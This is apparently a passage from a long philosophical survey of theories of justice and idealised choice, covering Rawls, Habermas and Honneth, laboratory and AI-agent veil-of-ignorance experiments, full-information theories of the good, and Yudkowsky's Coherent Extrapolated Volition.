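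This is more useful to Grace than being told what she would have agreed to behind a veil, because it directs attention to the power she actually has. But it settles less than Rawls's theory. O'Neill concedes that her principles are highly indeterminate, and replies that no principle, including those embedded in a tradition, determines its own application. The problem goes beyond application, however, because her test does not determine whether to maximise average income or help the worst-off most, and it leaves Hegel's question about why there should be property unanswered.

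Marey doubts that Kantians should begin with individual choosers. On her reading, Kant's political philosophy starts from the fact that people share a finite earth and cannot avoid affecting one another. They need a common political authority before they can have enforceable principles of justice, so no separate individuals, whether ideal or merely abstract, could choose those principles beforehand. This brings Kant closer to Hegel. But in Marey's account, political authority is needed because people must justify enforceable duties to one another, not because of any community's way of life.

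### How Rawls changed his defence

In *A Theory of Justice* Rawls places the real force of Kant's ethics in autonomy rather than in the test of universality, which he thinks cannot support a moral theory by itself. In a note he warns against the idea, which he traces back at least to Hegel, that Kant supplied only formal elements that would fit any moral theory. On Rawls's reading, people act autonomously when they act on principles that they would choose as free and equal rational beings, whatever their social position or particular desires. The veil of ignorance denies the parties the knowledge they would need to choose any other kind of principle, so Rawls offers the original position as a procedural interpretation of autonomy and the categorical imperative.

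Rawls uses this interpretation to answer an objection to Kant from Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian. Kant held that people realise their true selves by obeying the moral law. Sidgwick pointed out that, on Kant's account, a scoundrel chooses his bad life as freely as a saint chooses a good one, so Kant needs to explain why only the saint's life expresses a free self. Rawls accepts that Kant left this gap and fills it by making the choice collective. He argues that principles express our nature as free and equal beings only if all such beings would agree to them, and that nobody else would agree to the scoundrel's principles.

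The Kantian interpretation thus answers the charge of emptiness, because the principles depend on what free and equal people would want from their institutions as well as on logical consistency. Rawls gives up Kant's hope of a moral law for all rational beings as such. His parties know that they face moderate scarcity and competing claims, and he says that his theory does not apply to God and the angels. He also abandons Kant's sharp divisions between form and content and between reason and desire, which were among Hegel's main targets. But he still compares the original position to the point of view of Kant's noumenal self, the self as it is apart from the world of experience, and passages like this encouraged Sandel's criticism.

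Rawls (1980) set out the Kantian roots of his theory more fully in his Dewey Lectures, *Kantian Constructivism in Moral Theory*. Constructivism is the view that moral or political principles are justified as the result of a suitable procedure of practical reasoning. Its opponents include moral realists, who think correct principles match a moral order that exists whether or not anyone reasons about it. Rawls now began with a conception of citizens as free and equal persons who have the two moral powers. He called the fair conditions on their agreement "the reasonable" and the parties' pursuit of their own interests within those conditions "the rational", and gave the reasonable priority.

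Rawls based the primary goods on citizens' needs, which answered the complaint that they rested on a doubtful generalisation about what everybody wants. He also described justification as a practical task for a society rather than a problem about knowledge. These changes required him to admit that the procedure assumes a moral ideal of the person from the start. Someone can reject that ideal without being irrational, and will then have no reason to accept the result.

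Philosophers still disagree about how much truth Rawls claimed for his principles in 1980. *Rawls on Kantian Constructivism* argues that he took moral truth to be correspondence with facts determined by a procedure. A realist will ask whether slavery would become just if someone designed a procedure that permitted it. Rawls can answer that such a procedure would be unsuitable, but he would be relying on the conviction that slavery is wrong. Reflective equilibrium allows him to do this, but the realist will reply that the conviction was true all along.

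From 1985 Rawls took the ideal of free and equal citizens from the public culture of democracies, because he thought that people who want to justify principles to those who disagree with them must start from something both sides accept. This answered Sandel and also met the objection of religious citizens who do not regard autonomy as the highest value. Rawls wrote that the liberalism of Kant or Mill becomes "another sectarian doctrine" if anyone presents it as the only proper foundation for a constitutional government. He also said that his 1980 lectures should have had "political philosophy" in the title instead of "moral theory", and that by "Kantian" he had meant only a resemblance to Kant.

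Rawls gave up a good deal with this change. He no longer presented his theory as true, and he left open whether it could extend to societies with a different history. He kept autonomy only as a value that citizens realise in political life. He wrote in 1997 that political liberals simply call religious or authoritarian doctrines that reject democracy politically unreasonable, and that "nothing more need be said." If Grace's country has no tradition of treating women as equal citizens, the argument from public culture gives her little beyond the short list of human rights that Rawls required even of non-democratic societies.

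Kantians have their own reasons to regret the change. Bird-Pollan, in *Rawls*, points out that Kant tried to prove that we are rational and therefore committed to respecting one another, whereas Rawls attempts no such proof. Bird-Pollan thinks Rawls therefore never shows that we share the intuitions on which his theory depends. O'Neill, as Marey reconstructs her argument, thinks Rawls's starting point made the change inevitable. He let the parties reason about means to given ends, so the result risked depending on whatever people happen to want. To avoid this, he hid their wants behind a veil, but that left the parties with too little information to choose. He needed an ideal of the person to decide what to tell them, and he eventually justified that ideal by appealing to "our" tradition.

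### Is Rawls partly a Hegelian?

If principles draw their authority from ideas already present in democratic institutions, Rawls seems to have accepted much of what Hegel said. Sibyl Schwarzenbach argued this in *Rawls, Hegel, and Communitarianism* (1991). She thought communitarians who used Hegel against Rawls had missed how much the two share. Both look for the principles implicit in modern institutions, and both think people become free persons through social life. On her reading, Rawls keeps these ideas without Hegel's metaphysics.

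Rawls partly confirmed this in his *Lectures on the History of Moral Philosophy* (2000). He describes Hegel as a moderate, reforming liberal and places him, Kant and his own theory in a tradition he calls the liberalism of freedom. He also says *A Theory of Justice* follows Hegel in making the basic structure the first subject of justice. This is a real debt, but one could accept it and still justify principles in a Kantian way.

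The harder question is what gives the ideas in a public culture their authority. Rawls agrees with Walzer if they count because they are ours, but he remains closer to Kant if they count because we still accept them after comparing them with the alternatives, since that reflection could lead us to reject them. He usually writes as though reflection is the final authority. Gledhill connects this question with a problem that Habermas finds in Hegel: modern people cannot copy a model from the past, so modernity "has to create its normativity out of itself." They have to find standards within their own practices without simply approving of those practices.

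The British political philosopher Brian Barry thought Rawls did not need to limit the argument to people in democratic cultures. In *Justice as Impartiality* (1995), he defended liberal and egalitarian principles as valid for everyone. Instead of using the veil of ignorance, he followed T. M. Scanlon in imagining people who know who they are and what they want, but who are looking for principles that nobody could reasonably reject. A rich man would know that he is rich, but he could not cite his wealth as a good reason why someone else should have so much less.

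Barry defended neutrality between ways of life by arguing that nobody can be certain enough about a conception of the good to be justified in imposing it on people who reject it. Unlike an appeal to democratic culture, this argument applies to a theocrat as much as to a citizen of a democracy. The theocrat, however, will say that he is certain, and that God's word is good evidence. Barry must reply that this certainty is unjustified, and so enter the kind of religious dispute that Rawls wanted to keep out of politics. Barry shows that a liberal can still argue for universal principles, but only by taking a position that many believers will oppose.

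### Habermas and actual discussion

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas also defends universal principles, but he thinks the people affected must actually discuss them. Kant asks each person what she could will as a universal law, which she can answer alone, whereas Habermas asks her to submit her proposal to everyone else. Under his principle of universalisation, a norm is valid only if all those affected could freely accept the consequences and side effects that its general observance would foreseeably have for everyone's interests, and could prefer these to the results of the known alternatives.

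Suppose Grace's district is considering a rule that registers each plot of land in the name of one head of household. Habermas would want Grace, her husband, their neighbours and the land office to meet and explain how the rule would affect them, rather than ask what parties behind a veil of ignorance would say about it. Grace might point out that a widow could lose the land she farms. Her husband might reply that joint registration would make it harder to borrow. Either may discover that they misunderstood what they needed. Nobody has to forget who they are, because each person's knowledge of their own life is part of the evidence. Habermas's procedure thus includes the kind of discussion that Benhabib thought Rawls had left out.

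Habermas defends the principle of universalisation by examining what people assume when they argue seriously. They assume that anyone able to contribute may take part, that all may question any claim and express their own needs, and that only the better argument should decide the outcome. A chairman who sends the opponents home and then says that he convinced the whole village undermines his own claim. Habermas thinks that anyone who argues against these assumptions has to rely on them, and that they support the principle when combined with an understanding of what it means to justify a norm.

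The last step is doubtful. Albrecht Wellmer, who had worked with Habermas, objected in *Ethics and Dialogue* (1986) that the rules of argument are not yet moral rules. A landowner could let his labourers speak freely in a debate about wages and consistently think that he may do as he likes afterwards. Showing that he owes them justice outside the debate requires assuming that he must justify his conduct to them, which is much of what Habermas was trying to prove.

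Habermas asks in one essay whether Hegel's critique of Kant applies to his own theory, discourse ethics. He replies to the charge of emptiness that discourse ethics does not generate norms. People bring proposals and conflicts from their own lives, and the discussion tests them. Hegel also complained that a universal law ignores the particular case. Habermas answers that his principle takes consequences into account from the start, and that people need a further discussion to decide which justified norm is appropriate in a given situation.

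Habermas concedes more to Hegel on motivation. Being convinced by an argument does not make people act on it, so a universal morality depends on upbringing and institutions that support it. In a society that teaches children never to question their elders, Habermas's rules of discussion would have little effect. He rejects the comparison with the Terror because, under his rules, nobody may claim to know the common will before those affected have had a chance to disagree. This guards against such claims better than Rawls's language of agreement does.

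Habermas's procedure still relies on idealisations. No real meeting includes everyone affected, gives them unlimited time and removes every threat. If Grace's husband can punish her for speaking against him, her silence does not show that she agrees. Habermas accepts that people can only approximate these conditions, and uses them to criticise real meetings. But a critic who rejects the result of a real discussion must then say what people would have accepted in a better one, which again relies on imagined agreement. Someone must also imagine the arguments of infants and future generations, who cannot take part.

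### The exchange of 1995

In 1995 the *Journal of Philosophy* published Habermas's criticism of *Political Liberalism* and a long reply from Rawls. Habermas said that he admired the project and thought its main results correct, and he called the disagreement a family dispute. He objected first to the original position. Parties who pursue only their clients' interests cannot, he argued, fully understand what citizens with a sense of justice care about. They also treat rights as goods to distribute, although a right exists only in how people treat one another. And because the veil removes so much information, Rawls has to be sure from the outset that his basic ideas will survive everything people may later learn, which in Habermas's view a philosopher need not be if he leaves the decision to an open discussion.

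Habermas also asked whether an overlapping consensus shows that principles are justified or only that people accept them. Finally, he complained that citizens in Rawls's just society would find the most important questions already settled. They could live under its constitution but could not "reignite the radical democratic embers of the original position" in their own political life.

Rawls replied to Habermas that the original position is only an analytical device, which citizens have to judge in what he called an omnilogue, a discussion among all of them in which philosophers have no special authority. He denied that an overlapping consensus is like an opinion poll. One first works out a political conception from its own values, and only then asks whether citizens with different religions and philosophies can each find reasons to support it. He also held that every generation may argue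 about the constitution and amend it, and that the basic rights help make such argument free. He added that Habermas relies on a general theory of reason and communication, which many religious citizens would reject.

Habermas claimed to leave the substance of justice to the participants. Rawls's most effective reply was that values such as equality and impartiality already shape their discussion, and that without these values we would have no reason to trust its outcome. If the villagers met under ideal conditions and still voted to make Grace a servant, Habermas would surely say that something had gone wrong in the discussion. He too, therefore, uses substantive convictions to decide which procedure, or which use of it, to accept.

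Gledhill nevertheless thinks that Habermas deals better with the problem of finding standards within modern practice, because he looks for them in the practice of argument itself. These standards are not specific to democracies, since people everywhere argue and try to convince one another. Rawls has the advantage when people have to choose institutions now. His principles give definite guidance on the distribution of income, whereas Habermas can say only that those affected should discuss it, and they may never agree.

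### Honneth's reconstruction of existing institutions

Axel Honneth, a German philosopher and former assistant to Habermas, gives up testing principles by a procedure. Whiteley (2024), in *Honneth's Project of Normative Reconstruction*, explains that Honneth regards Kantian theories of justice as "decoupled from an analysis of society." He also thinks Habermas begins too late, because before Grace can argue about land at a meeting, the others must see her as someone whose words count. If they laugh when she stands up, she can feel the injury before anyone puts it into words. Honneth therefore looks for the basis of criticism in people's expectations of mutual recognition, in which they respect and value others and are respected and valued in return. Feelings of humiliation are often the first sign that a society has failed to meet these expectations.

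In *Freedom's Right* (2011) Honneth turns Hegel's account of ethical life into a method for studying modern societies. He calls it normative reconstruction, and it has four steps:

1. Identify the values that members of a society have to share in order to keep its main institutions going. Honneth thinks that in modern Western societies these values come together in individual freedom.
2. Treat justice as whatever allows people to realise those values in each area of life, instead of deriving its principles separately and applying them afterwards.
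3. Trace the history of existing institutions and pick out the practices that help to realise the values.
4. Use the promise that one finds in these practices to criticise the institutions where they fall short of it.

Honneth is most interested in what he calls social freedom, which people have when they can pursue their own aims through the aims of others. Two friends who confide in each other have it, since neither experiences the other's needs as an obstacle. He looks for social freedom in personal relationships, the market and democratic politics. The modern family, for example, has slowly moved from the rule of a father towards a partnership in which each member can count on the others' care. A critic can use this development against Grace's husband, who says that they are a family and should look after one another, but keeps 40 per cent of the income and all of the land. Nobody needs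 an original position to see what is wrong with that, and the husband may find the criticism harder to dismiss because it starts from something he claims to believe.

The difficulty lies in the third step. Grace's husband could reconstruct the same history differently, and say that obedience to the head of the household held families together until outside ideas weakened it. Honneth must explain why partnership fulfils the promise of the family and obedience does not. The market is an even harder case. Honneth argues that people can accept it as legitimate only if it lets them satisfy one another's needs on fair terms, and he treats the weakening of unions and labour protections as a wrong turn. Timo Jütten objected in 2015 that the market may never have contained such a promise. Many people value it because it lets them pursue their own interests without having to care about anyone else's,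 and for them deregulation might count as progress.

In *Redistribution or Recognition?* (2003), written with Nancy Fraser, Honneth proposed that a change is progress if it brings more people into relations of mutual recognition, or allows people to gain recognition for more parts of their personality. By this standard, partnership is better than obedience because it includes Grace as an equal. But if Honneth takes the standard from modern societies, it cannot show that they have improved on what came before. If he can defend it to people who do not already share it, he is offering the sort of general argument he criticised Kantians for making.

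Whiteley thinks Honneth should accept this and combine his method with a form of Kantian constructivism. The two fit together fairly well. Honneth's history explains how Grace and others learned to object to treatment that earlier generations endured, and it identifies institutions that already recognise equality to some degree. But Honneth also needs a reason that does not depend on which side won if he is to tell Grace's husband that their objections are justified and that the change was more than one of fashion.

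## Experiments behind a veil of ignorance

Rawls worked out by argument what the parties would choose, and most of his critics also relied on argument. Since the 1980s some social scientists have instead put real people in situations that resemble the original position and recorded their choices. In 2026 researchers repeated one of these experiments with AI language models.

A researcher can find out whether hiding people's position from them changes their choices by comparing them with people who know their position. Repeating the experiment in several countries can also show whether people's backgrounds still influence their choices behind the veil. Communitarians would expect this, since a student who does not know what she will be paid still has her language and her ideas about work and need. But no experiment of this kind can test whether the chosen principle is just. Most people behind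 the veil might vote to let the poorest starve, for example, because they were willing to take a foolish risk.

### Students choosing a rule for incomes

Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, tested whether groups behind a veil would agree unanimously, and whether they would choose the difference principle. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) give the fullest account of this research in *Choosing Justice*, which reports 98 experiments at universities in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw. Each group had five students, who first read about four principles. One maximises the lowest income, the experimenters' version of the difference principle. Another maximises the average income, as Harsanyi recommended. The other two also maximise the average, but one guarantees everyone a minimum income, or floor, and the other limits the gap between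 the richest and the poorest. Students who wanted a floor or a limit had to name the amount.

A sample problem in the instructions listed yearly household incomes for five classes under four distributions. The averages below assume that the classes, from richest to poorest, contain 5, 10, 50, 25 and 10 per cent of households.

| Distribution | Highest income | Lowest income | Average | Principle that selects it |
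|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32,000 | $12,000 | $20,750 | Highest average |
| 2 | $28,000 | $13,000 | $19,150 | Highest average with a gap of at most $15,000 |
| 3 | $31,000 | $14,000 | $19,850 | Highest average with a floor of $14,000 |
| 4 | $21,000 | $15,000 | $18,050 | Highest floor |

Moving from the fourth distribution to the third costs the poorest households $1,000 a year and raises the average by $1,800.

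In most of the experiments, each student then chose a principle alone four times. After each choice, she drew a slip from a bag to learn her income class, and received a dollar for every $10,000 of that class's income. The slip also showed what she would have earned under the other principles. One slip was worth $1.30 under the highest floor and 60 cents under the highest average. The group then discussed the principles, for about 25 minutes on average, and voted by secret ballot. More money was now at stake, and the students no longer knew which distributions were available. If they failed to agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

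Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, 63 chose the highest average with a floor. Ten chose the highest average alone, seven chose to limit the gap, and only one chose the highest floor. Groups reached agreement easily. Of the 83 required to decide unanimously, 76 did. The other seven were all in Warsaw, where the experimenters had mistakenly ended the discussion after five minutes.

The students mostly wanted to rule out destitution without giving up the chance of a high income. One said he wanted to be rich but added, "I don't want the feeling that there are people hungry." Others feared that people with a generous guaranteed income would stop working. Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote the philosopher R. M. Hare, who argued in 1973 that Rawls's reasons for caution are really reasons for insurance. People insure a house against fire because losing it would be a calamity, but they do not sacrifice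 every larger gain to make the worst outcome slightly better.

If Rawls was predicting what students would do, he was right that they would agree unanimously but wrong about which principle they would choose. The result is weaker evidence against his principle than against that prediction, because his reasons for maximin hardly applied. He had in mind a permanent choice that might deprive somebody of their liberty or livelihood, whereas an unlucky student lost a few dollars. The experimenters tried to make the stakes feel higher by lowering the worst incomes in some versions and, in others, crediting each student with $40 and having the group choose how to distribute losses from it. But nobody had to live with the outcome. The students also preferred the kind of mixed rule that Rawls admitted was harder to argue against than utilitarianism.

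The students' backgrounds showed most clearly in the level at which they set the floor. The average was $11,272 in Florida, $10,269 in Manitoba and $10,983 in Maryland, a little above a poverty line of about $10,000, but $19,733 in Warsaw. Frohlich and Oppenheimer stress that the same principle was popular in Reagan's America, in a Canadian province with a socialist government and in communist Poland. Walzer could reply that the groups agreed on the form of a principle but disagreed about what a decent minimum is. Rawls had raised the same difficulty about floors. However, only nine Warsaw groups set a floor, after very short discussions, and they may have had little idea what an income in dollars would buy.

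The transcripts also record one student who was drawn to the highest floor and then rejected it, asking, "Why would I want to work really hard and give them my money?" Yet in most of the experiments nobody worked for the money, which depended on a random draw. The student was assuming a society where people own what they earn before anyone decides how to share it. Rawls's parties cannot start from that assumption, because they are choosing the principles that will determine who is entitled to what.

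### Saving more people or helping the worst-off

These experiments did not include groups that knew their incomes when they chose, so they could not measure the effect of the veil. Later researchers compared people who had reasoned behind a veil with people who had not. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments with over 6,000 participants. Participants in the veil condition first considered a veiled version of a moral dilemma and then answered the ordinary version.

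In the best-known dilemma, someone can push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that will otherwise kill five people. Behind the veil, participants imagine that they are equally likely to be any of these six people. They would have one chance in six of dying if someone pushes the man, and five in six if nobody does. After this exercise, participants were more willing to approve of pushing him. Huang and colleagues found similar shifts in a medical dilemma, in a real choice between a more and a less effective charity, and in judgements about policy for self-driving cars. They also tested whether participants were anchoring on an earlier answer, reasoning about probabilities or taking other people's perspectives in a general way, and concluded that none of these explained the results.

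The participants chose more as Harsanyi would expect than as Rawls would, but the set-up favours Harsanyi because it gives them the equal probabilities that Rawls withholds from the parties. Maximin also cannot settle the footbridge case, since the worst outcome is death whether or not anyone pushes the man. Participants therefore had little to go on except the number of deaths.

In *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue that such findings support consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. The findings do not support that conclusion, because someone may admit that she would have accepted the gamble behind the veil and still deny that this permits anyone to kill the man, who never accepted it. Frohlich and Oppenheimer similarly claim that experimenters can discover what is fair, as long as the conditions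 make people reason impartially. They still need to show that impartiality is enough for fairness, which they cannot do by counting votes.

The veil has a clearer use when it hides a single fact that would bias people. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked 414 people, then another 1,276, who should receive a scarce ventilator in the COVID-19 pandemic. Older participants opposed favouring younger patients, but supported it when they imagined not knowing their own age. This is good evidence that they had been favouring themselves, but it does not prove that they were wrong to think an older patient has an equal claim.

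Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, studied a choice between helping the worst-off and producing the most overall. They recruited a British sample of 2,508 people online for five studies of a game about harvesting trees. Each participant had one of four fields, some with far more trees than others, and chose a rule for an AI assistant. The assistant could either help the players who started with the poorest fields or work in the richest fields to collect as many trees as possible. Some participants knew their own field when they chose and others did not. The other three players were computer programs, although in most of the studies participants believed they were playing with people.

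The veil made participants more likely to choose to help the worst-off, and most of those behind it did so. In the first study, the odds of this choice were 9.3 times as high behind the veil, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 2.7 to 37.6. In two larger studies, the odds ratios were 2.6 and 2.2. A ratio of 2.6 would correspond, for instance, to a rise from 50 to 72 per cent in the share of participants choosing to help. These participants were not offered the option of a floor, however, so their choice does not conflict with that of the students in Manitoba or Maryland. Rawls himself said that his argument depends on the list of alternatives.

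The wording of the rules also seems to have mattered. In the fifth study, the researchers replaced the descriptions with "Principle A" and "Principle B" and left only bar charts of the results. The veil then had no statistically significant effect on the choice. An analysis of 196 people could have missed a moderate effect, but the result suggests that participants relied partly on the phrase "most disadvantaged". This fits Taylor's view that people make moral judgements from within a shared language. Weidinger and colleagues similarly conclude that people may need a verbal description of a principle to reason about it morally.

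The researchers also argue that participants behind the veil were thinking more about fairness than about protecting themselves from risk. In the first study, mentions of fairness accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in their choices, and attitudes to risk for 6.5 per cent. But participants explained their choices after making them, and may have been looking for a respectable reason. In the fourth study, participants knew that the other players were programs, and those behind the veil still chose to help the worst-off more often than those who were not. It is hard to see how a program could be treated unfairly, so some participants were probably protecting themselves in case they got a poor field. But in that study too, mentions of fairness predicted choices better than attitudes to risk did.

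After the harvest, the researchers gave participants a new field at random and asked them to choose again. In the second study, 66 per cent of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off kept to that rule when the other rule would now have suited them better, compared with 30 per cent of those who had made the same choice knowing their field. This gives some support to Rawls's hope that people will stand by principles after the veil lifts. But the second choice was hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by keeping to the rule. Many of those who had known their field had presumably picked the rule that favoured them, and had the same reason to switch when their field changed. The veil also did not make every choice more stable. Among those who had first chosen the largest harvest and would now have done better under the other rule, 29 per cent of the veiled group and 33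 per cent of the others repeated their choice.

### Language models in the students' place

In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) repeated the students' experiment with groups of AI agents, each a language model with a role, a memory and a task. They call this translation, because every feature of the original needed a counterpart. The researchers prompted the agents to behave like college students and replaced real money with a bank balance in the prompt. The agents spoke in turn for up to ten rounds before a secret ballot. They could not ask questions or propose principles of their own, and they took no comprehension test.

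The main experiment used three versions of Google's Gemini 2.5. The researchers then ran groups on models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek, ChatGLM and Qwen) and from the American companies OpenAI and xAI. They also ran the Gemini models again, varying the language of the prompts. They used 34 of the student groups for comparison.

| Group's choice | Students | Gemini | Chinese models | US models | English | Mandarin | Spanish |
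|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest floor | 1 | 0 | 14 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Highest average | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average with a floor | 23 | 29 | 15 | 21 | 30 | 27 | 17 |
| Average with a limited gap | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Failed to agree | 7 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 15 |
| Total | 34 | 33 | 33 | 33 | 34 | 34 | 34 |

The groups in each language condition add up to 34, but the researchers say they used 33 and do not explain the difference. They call the effects of model and language significant but report no test statistics.

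Deck and colleagues conclude that the agents agreed more readily than people, since 3 of 33 Gemini groups failed to reach agreement compared with 7 of 34 student groups. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the seven student groups were probably the ones in Warsaw whose discussions ended after five minutes. Frohlich and Oppenheimer record no other failures, and students who had enough time always agreed. Among the groups that reached agreement, 29 of 30 Gemini groups and 23 of 27 student groups chose the floor. The agents' choices were more uniform, but the difference is not large for samples of this size.

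The choice of model affected what the groups of agents agreed on. Among the groups that agreed, 14 of the 29 running on Chinese models chose the highest floor, compared with 4 of the 27 on US models. Language mainly affected whether groups agreed at all. Fifteen of the 34 Spanish groups failed to agree, but 17 of the other 19 chose the average with a floor, as did nearly all the English and Mandarin groups.

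### What shows through the veil

A communitarian may think culture influenced these results. Language models learn from human writing, and their developers then train them to give answers the developers consider good. An agent that does not know its income class therefore still starts with much of what people have written about justice. The Chinese models' greater concern for the worst-off might come from this background.

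The rest of the table makes this explanation less convincing. If that concern came with the Chinese language, the Gemini agents should have shared it when they worked in Mandarin, but only one group in 34 did. The concern might instead come from the Chinese companies' choice of training material, or from differences in size and skill that have little to do with culture. The published totals combine three Chinese models, so we cannot tell whether all three favoured the highest floor. The American models differed among themselves, since four groups on OpenAI's and xAI's models chose the highest floor and none of the main Gemini groups did. Before attributing any of this to national culture, we would want at least results from human groups in China and in Spanish-speaking countries.

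Some of the pattern may be an artefact of prompts and procedure. The agents had a limited number of rounds, so a group that was slow to agree counted as a failure, and a slightly awkward Spanish translation might have slowed agreement. Deck and colleagues report that the Spanish-language agents began with more varied preferences and kept more of that variety, but they acknowledge that their study provides little evidence about the causes. The original experiment's results have also been in print for decades, so they may have been in the models' training data. An agent that reproduced the published result would choose the floor without weighing the alternatives. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones might choose differently.

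The groups of agents faced the same four principles under the same procedure, but different models settled on different principles, so the veil alone did not determine their choices. This supports the modest form of Hegel's objection, that ignorance of one's position does not by itself select a principle. The experiment cannot show whether hiding a position changes an agent's choice, because no agents knew their positions in advance, and the payoffs were only numbers in a prompt.

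A follower of Rawls can reply that none of these veils is thick enough to test Rawls's theory. The students knew their own values, temperament and culture, which Rawls hides from the parties. Frohlich and Oppenheimer admit that their subjects knew who they were, but think it is enough that the subjects could not predict their incomes. That removes the temptation to favour one's own income class, but not any moral views a student has formed by growing up in a particular society. Participants also had information about their chances that Rawls denies the parties. In their individual rounds, for example, the students saw the average income of each distribution, which combines the incomes with their probabilities. University students are also a narrow sample, since few of them have raised a family on a low wage or expect to.

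Rawls cannot rely too heavily on this reply. Anyone who reasons their way into the original position, including a philosopher working alone, still has their upbringing, just as a student in Manitoba does. The students' transcripts are also as open to inspection as the philosopher's arguments. One student said that without a floor there would be more crime, which would raise everyone's insurance and health costs. The parties could use that argument, because it relies only on a general claim about society, but they could not use the complaint about giving away "my money".

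## Choosing values by what people would want under ideal conditions

The veil of ignorance takes information away from the people who choose, but other idealised procedures ask what people would want if they knew everything relevant and reasoned without mistakes. Clara, a hypothetical twenty-four-year-old, has spent three years in a convent and must soon decide whether to take her final vows or leave, perhaps to marry and have children. Unlike the parties in the original position, an idealised version of Clara would know who she is, what she believes and whom she loves. But she would also know a great deal that Clara does not, and critics doubt that such a person could still speak for Clara.

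### Advice from a better-informed self

The American philosopher Peter Railton gave a well-known version of the theory in two 1986 papers. In one, "Moral Realism", a traveller called Lonnie feels miserable and wants a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will be hard for him to digest. If he knew everything about his body and circumstances, he would want his actual self to drink clear fluids instead. On Railton's view, clear fluids are therefore good for Lonnie even if he doesn't want them.

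Railton asks what the informed Lonnie would want for the actual Lonnie, rather than for himself. Someone who had mastered mathematics might want to spend his days proving theorems, but that would be poor advice for a labourer who never learned algebra. The adviser has to imagine being in the labourer's position, with his abilities.

Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, criticises such theories but explains their appeal. If Clara's good were unconnected to anything that moves her, it would be hard to see why she should care about it. Railton keeps the connection, because the adviser starts from Clara's own desires, but still allows her to be wrong about what is good for her.

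### Whether anyone could judge every life

Clara's adviser has to know what it is like to grow old in a convent and what it is like to raise a family. Facts about these lives may not be enough, because reading about having a child is different from having one. Sobel (1994) concluded in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable. In *Against utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern reconstructs the argument and distinguishes two ways an adviser might gain the experience. She could live the lives one after another and remember them all. But if she entered the convent with memories of forty years of marriage, she would not learn what it is like for a nun who has never been married. Or she could forget each life before starting the next and recover all her memories at the end. She would then have several judgements, each made in ignorance of the other lives, and no obvious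 rule for combining them.

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, also uses the choice between a religious and a secular life. In a review of the article, Norlin (1995) explains Rosati's point by contrasting this choice with one between ice cream flavours. Eating liquorice ice cream doesn't change a person's tastes, so she can try peach afterwards and compare the two. But a way of life develops some sensibilities and suppresses others, and a person may already have to be of a certain sort to appreciate it fully. An adviser who could fully appreciate both of Clara's possible lives might have to be so changeable that she had no settled character from which to prefer one of them.

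Rosati's other objection is that Clara may not care what such an adviser wants. Suppose a man freely points out his friends' faults without realising how much this hurts them. His adviser must have enough empathy to know how they feel, and will probably want him to stop. But if the man lacks empathy, this may not move him, just as someone who hates chocolate wouldn't be moved to learn that an imaginary version of himself loves it. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals can count among their motivations. If the man wishes he were kinder, the adviser's view already matters to him. This is a good answer for him, but not for someone without that wish.

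Norlin also points out that Rosati does not prove such an adviser impossible, and that her arguments apply only to theories that require the adviser to know everything about a person's options. A more modest theory could appeal to what Clara would want if she knew as much as she is able to learn. She could talk to women who left the convent and women who stayed, and live at home for a few months before deciding. Gwern similarly objects that Sobel demands a judge who never errs, which no moral theory could provide. People do compare very different lives, at least roughly, and most would agree that a day with a good book is better than a day of being beaten up. But anyone who accepts this defence must give up the hope that full information would always let us rank one life above another.

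Murphy (1999) notes that Sobel's objection closely resembles Sandel's objection to Rawls. Sandel thought the parties were too detached from the particular circumstances in which people make decisions. Sobel argues that the limits an ideal adviser lacks "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value." Clara's vows matter to her partly because she has only one life and is giving up marriage for them. An adviser who has experienced both lives has given up neither, so adding information can remove some of a choice's meaning, just as hiding information can.

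### Extrapolating everyone's wishes

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky extended the idea from one person to all of humanity. He asked what goal programmers should give to a future AI far more capable than any human. He distrusted lists of moral principles because the programmers would get some wrong and might never be able to correct them. He proposed that the AI should instead act on what humanity would want if it knew more, thought better and had developed further together, where those wishes agree.

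The procedure uses the wishes of everyone alive at the start. The programmers' wishes count for no more than anyone else's, and Yudkowsky would let the outcome of the first round determine whether the next includes chimpanzees. The AI models each person's mind and works out how that person's wishes would change with more knowledge and more time to think. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would carry out his request without helping him. More time to think could also improve his wishes, because he might find an easier way to get what he wants.

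Yudkowsky also idealises people's characters. In his example, Fred says he wants to kill Steve because Steve hurts others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill and hopes to become someone who does not hate. A less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as something Fred wants on reflection. This does more than correct a factual mistake, because it lets one of Fred's wishes overrule another.

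Yudkowsky introduces three rough measures for comparing the results. Spread is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wish is, muddle is how far it contradicts itself, and distance is how hard it would be to explain to the person today. Wishes cohere when many people strongly share them, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. A majority is not enough, because a weak, muddled preference held by 60 per cent of people might be outweighed by a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent.

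The AI needs more agreement to steer people towards a particular future than to prevent something. If our distant future selves would probably love cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI should not fill our lives with it, but might stop people from destroying it. Where people's wishes diverge, the AI leaves the options open and waits for them to decide. If their wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it asks a programmer or shuts itself down.

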